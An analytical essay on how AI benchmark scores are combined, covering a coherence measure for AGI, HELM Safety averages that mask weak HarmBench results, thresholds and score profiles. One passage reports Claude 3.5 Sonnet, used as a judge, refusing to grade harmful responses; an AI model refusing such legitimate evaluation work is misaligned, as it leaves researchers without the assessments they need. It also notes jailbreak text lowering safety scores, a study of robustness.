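Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that the arithmetic mean can make a system look general when it fails completely in an essential domain. The paper proposes averaging the power means themselves. If M(p) is the power mean of the domain scores, the coherence measure is

½ × ∫ M(p) dp, from p = −1 to p = 1

A zero would reduce M(p) to zero whenever p is 0 or negative, so Fourati replaces each zero with a floor of one-millionth of full marks. The results, in per cent, are:

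| Model | p = 1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0 | p = −0.5 | p = −1 | Coherence measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| GPT-5 | 58 | 50 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 24 |

(Fourati gives GPT-5's mean as 58, but the ten published scores add up to 57.)

A system that scored 57 per cent in every domain would also score 57 on this measure, so GPT-5's drop to 24 comes entirely from the unevenness of its scores. Most of the drop comes from memory storage, where GPT-5 scores practically zero. Because of that score, the negative half of the range contributes almost nothing, whatever the other nine scores are.

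The result also depends heavily on the floor. Recalculating from the 57-point profile gives a coherence score of about 23 with Fourati's floor, a millionth of full marks, but about 36 with a floor of 1 per cent. The same change would raise the arithmetic mean by only 0.1. Hendrycks and colleagues publish domain scores in whole points out of ten, which are too coarse to distinguish between these floors.

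The designer's decision to split or merge domains also affects the score, and it matters much more under a strict rule such as the geometric mean. If Hendrycks and colleagues had treated memory storage and retrieval as one domain, with the average score of 2 out of 10, GPT-5's geometric mean would have been 54 instead of about 15. Its arithmetic mean would have risen only from 57 to 61.

Each domain score is an average that can hide a zero. Fourati lists the components of GPT-5's 7 points for reasoning. The model got full marks on deduction, planning and inferring what other people think, half marks on induction, and zero on adapting to rules it must work out from feedback. A weighted geometric mean of these components would be 1.9 points. GPT-5's 4 points for retrieval include a zero for avoiding hallucinations, which are false statements presented as fact. If a strict rule is applied only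 to the ten domain totals, strong components can still fully compensate for weak ones within each domain.

Fourati also considers a hypothetical successor that differs from GPT-5 only in scoring 30 per cent in memory storage. Its arithmetic mean would be three points higher, but its coherence score would be about 54. A system with zero in storage and full marks in the other nine domains would have a coherence score of about 38. Ranking the successor above this system makes sense if storage is a precondition for nearly everything else that people want from a general system. An assistant that has to learn a company's procedures over several months needs storage.

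The paper's evidence that cognitive domains depend on one another comes largely from humans. People who do well in one domain tend to do well in others, and limits on working memory can hold back reasoning. But GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing without any long-term memory storage, so the human pattern does not carry over directly to AI models.

Fourati argues that hard benchmarks support the lower totals. GPT-5 solved about 10 or 18 per cent of the visual puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, depending on the version, which is closer to the total of 24 than to the total of 58. This is weak evidence, because a percentage of puzzles solved and a percentage of human proficiency are different quantities. With enough benchmarks to choose from, one can also find a score close to almost any total. In the paper's data, GPT-5.1 scores 94 on one mathematics competition, AIME 2025, and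 1 on another, MathArena Apex.

Those data cover 17 benchmarks and four models. Gemini 3 Pro has the best score on 16 of the benchmarks and comes first under any power mean, with an arithmetic mean of 72 and a coherence score of 67. The order below it depends on the choice of mean. GPT-5.1 beats Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 13 of the 17 benchmarks and has the higher arithmetic mean, 58.2 to 56.5, but Claude has the higher geometric mean, 42.3 to 39.7.

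That reversal depends on ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests whether a model can understand a computer screen. Claude scored 36.2 and GPT-5.1 scored 3.5. Without this benchmark, GPT-5.1 would lead by 46.2 to 42.7. Someone who wants a model to operate software would be right to weight the gap heavily, but the geometric mean does so for every user. The geometric mean also magnifies trivial gaps near zero. On MathArena Apex, Claude's lead of 1.6 to 1.0 counts as much as a lead of 80 to 50 would on another benchmark.

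### A good safety average with a bad result inside it

Stanford's HELM team publishes a safety leaderboard that ranks models by the plain mean of five tests, each scaled from 0 to 1, with higher scores for safer behaviour. Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) describe them in *HELM Safety*:

- HarmBench asks for help with harms such as fraud, harassment and misinformation.
- SimpleSafetyTests consists of 100 short and plainly dangerous requests.
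- BBQ checks whether a model relies on social stereotypes when it answers questions.
- AnthropicRedTeam uses conversations from attempts to provoke harmful behaviour.
- XSTest mixes unsafe requests with harmless ones that only sound dangerous, such as how to kill a process on a computer, and so also penalises needless refusals.

The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit organisation concerned with large-scale risks, reprints the scores of six models from a release of October 2025. The last column is a Borda count calculated from these rounded scores, with half a point for a tie:

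| Model | HarmBench | Simple-SafetyTests | BBQ | Anthropic-RedTeam | XSTest | Mean | Borda points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 17 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.65 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 15 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.66 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 11.5 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.47 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 7 |
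| Grok-4 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.84 | 4.5 |

Grok-4 has a respectable mean of 0.84 but scores 0.40 on HarmBench. Gemini 2.5 Pro averages 0.91 but scores 0.65 there. The other four tests are close to saturated, with no score below 0.92, which keeps every mean high. A model that scored 0.92 on each of them and zero on HarmBench would still average 0.74.

The average hides the size of these failures more than it distorts the ranking. HarmBench scores vary by far the most, so they largely determine the order by mean, much as CoLA scores did on GLUE. Ranking the six models by HarmBench alone would only swap Gemini and Llama. The mean therefore doesn't badly mislead a reader who is comparing the models, but it could mislead one who sees Grok-4's 0.84 and concludes that the model is mostly safe.

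Borda count gives the same order as the mean, and it also lets strong results on some benchmarks offset a weak one. Gemini gets five points for a lead of 0.01 on AnthropicRedTeam and another five for a lead of 0.02 on XSTest. If its HarmBench score fell from 0.65 to 0.48, its Borda total would not change, because it would still be ahead of the same two models. Even a HarmBench score of zero would lower its total by only two points, to 13, and it would remain third, whereas its mean would drop to 0.78, the lowest of the six.

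An average can also hide which kinds of risk separate two models. On AIR-Bench, another safety test whose results the Future of Life Institute (2025) reprints, GPT-5 averages 0.93 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet 0.90. Claude is ahead on content safety and societal risks, and the two tie on legal risks. GPT-5's higher average comes from system and operational risks, where it leads 0.98 to 0.81. A company that worries mainly about harmful content would have reason to rank Claude first.

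Grading a model on its average can also hide a weak score. EuroSafeAI's *Research Output* presents an index that weights its dimensions equally and grades totals from 65 to 79 "Good" and totals below 50 "Poor". DeepSeek V4 Pro has 49, 93 and 68 on the three scores shown. These average 70, which is graded "Good", although a total of 49 would be graded "Poor".

### Harms that no test measures

A harm that no test measures has no effect on the combined score under any rule, including the minimum, which is only the worst of the measured results. Kaiyom and colleagues write that HELM Safety cannot designate models as safe because its tests do not cover all risks or examine any of them in enough depth.

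A single test can also leave a weakness unmeasured. According to Stanford AIMS's *HarmBench* page, HELM puts each harmful request to the model directly, while the original HarmBench wraps the requests in 16 methods of attack. Kaiyom and colleagues separately tried one such method, adding text designed to break through a model's safeguards, and scores fell by about a quarter on average. GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 0.63 to 0.28, GPT-4 Turbo from 0.90 to 0.60, and GPT-4o mini from 0.85 to 0.77, which put GPT-4o mini ahead of GPT-4 Turbo. A leaderboard that uses only direct requests gives no weight to this difference in resistance.

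Other harms are hard to test for. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades AI companies on their safety practices. It lists self-harm linked to chatbots, effects on education and concentration of power among the harms that standard benchmarks miss, and advises readers to treat benchmark performance as a floor, not a full picture.

Users can write tests for some of what is missing. *Automated Safety Evaluations Across 20 Large Language Models* (Contreras, 2025) describes a commercial platform that turns a written safety policy into adversarial prompts and uses an AI system to score the answers. The company behind the platform ran the study, so its account is not independent. Across ten domains, the 20 models' mean scores ranged from 52.4 to 86.2 per cent. A customised test can give a neglected harm some weight only if someone has already thought of that harm.

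### What strict rules cost

Scoring each model by its minimum would show Grok-4's 0.40 but ignore nearly everything else. Five of the six models in the HELM table score lowest on HarmBench. GPT-5's lowest score is 0.97, on two other tests, and it still ranks first. The ranking by minimum is therefore the same as the ranking on HarmBench.

Any fault in that test would then directly affect the ranking. Such faults are a realistic worry because language models grade the answers. Kaiyom and colleagues tried several models as judges on one model's HarmBench responses, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet returned a usable grade for only 73 per cent of them, largely because it refused to assess harmful text. They chose two judges that rarely failed in this way, but a judge can also grade a response wrongly. An error of 0.05 on HarmBench changes a model's mean by 0.01, but it changes the model's minimum by the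 full 0.05 if HarmBench is its weakest test.

Chance also lowers a model's minimum score. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 80 per cent on each of ten 100-question tests. Its mean score will be about 80, with a standard error of 1.3, but its lowest score will be about 74 on average, because at least one of the ten results is likely to be unlucky. With 50 such tests, the expected minimum is about 71. Adding tests lowers the expected minimum even though the model's ability is the same, so minimum scores are not comparable between models tested on different numbers of tasks.

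The minimum is also a poor measure of progress because it changes only when the weakest score does, which is why Fourati rejects it. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both have a minimum of zero in the AGI table, although GPT-5 gained 30 points. The minimum can produce many ties, too. In the *AI Safety Index*, six of the nine companies received an F for existential safety, which covers their plans for controlling highly advanced AI. Ranked by minimum grade, all six would tie for last place, even though their overall grades range from Meta's D+ to Mistral's F.

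The geometric mean avoids most of these ties, but it has problems with zeros and may penalize a low score too little when scores are well above zero. Grok-4's geometric mean on the five safety tests is 0.80, only 0.04 below its arithmetic mean, so a reader still couldn't tell that one score was 0.40. Moving the zero point can also reverse the geometric mean's ranking. In the four-task example, adding three points to every score puts A back ahead of B.

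The Human Development Index is the best-known precedent for this change. In 2010 the United Nations Development Programme began combining health, education and income with a geometric mean instead of an arithmetic one, so that high income could no longer fully make up for poor health. The index rescales each dimension from a fixed lower limit, such as a life expectancy of 20 years, which countries today far exceed. The geometric mean is harder to defend for AI models, which sometimes score zero and whose tests have no agreed lower limits.

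### Thresholds, profiles and a second number

Thresholds limit how far a high score on one dimension can make up for a low score on another, without penalising every imbalance. A model must reach a minimum score on each dimension, and only the models that pass are ranked by their mean scores. A threshold of 0.6 on every HELM Safety test would exclude Grok-4 and DeepSeek R1, and one of 0.9 would leave only GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Credo AI, which sells software for managing AI risks, uses a version of this idea in its leaderboard, which directs users to a table of "non-negotiables" that they check separately from a model's score.

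This suits safety well, because many users would not accept certain harms in exchange for better results elsewhere. It also means that one model's result doesn't depend on which other models are listed. But the thresholds are hard to choose. A minimum of 0.655 on HarmBench would admit Llama at 0.66 and exclude Gemini at 0.65, even though a test of 400 requests has a standard error of up to 0.024 at that level. A threshold must also reflect safety outside the test. Many people who would have accepted GPT-4 Turbo's score of 0.90 on direct requests would have rejected its 0.60 under attack.

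The Future of Life Institute criticises AI companies' safety frameworks for sometimes lacking quantitative thresholds. It describes xAI's thresholds as effectively non-binding because no procedure connects a breach to a decision about release.

Publishing the whole profile of scores avoids choosing an exchange rate or a limit. The *AI Safety Index* gives each company a grade in each of six domains and an overall grade calculated from the average of the six domain scores. Anthropic had the highest overall grade, a C+, but its domain grades included a B+ for information sharing and a D+ for existential safety. Hendrycks and colleagues also publish all ten domain scores, so Fourati and others can apply different rules to them.

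A profile is little help for ranking models, however. Without trade-offs between tests, one model ranks above another only if it does at least as well on every test and better on at least one. This rule ranks 5 of the 15 pairs in the HELM table. Claude Sonnet 4.5 leads Grok-4 by 0.52 on HarmBench but does not rank above it, because Grok-4 is ahead by 0.01 on XSTest. Readers therefore have to weigh the scores themselves, and with dozens of tests most will probably go back to the average.

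A simpler remedy is to print the lowest score and the name of its test next to the mean. Grok-4's entry would show 0.84, with a low of 0.40 on HarmBench, and GPT-5's AGI score would show 57 per cent, with a low of zero in memory storage. The mean would still rise with progress in any dimension, and readers could judge from the named test whether the weakness is real and whether it matters to them. This would have corrected the most misleading entries in the HELM table with almost no extra work, and for general leaderboards it seems a better default than any single strict rule.

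Reporting the lowest score does not replace thresholds where a particular failure is unacceptable. It also shows only one weak dimension, so GPT-4, with four zeros, would look the same as GPT-5, with one. Counting the dimensions below a stated level would show the difference.
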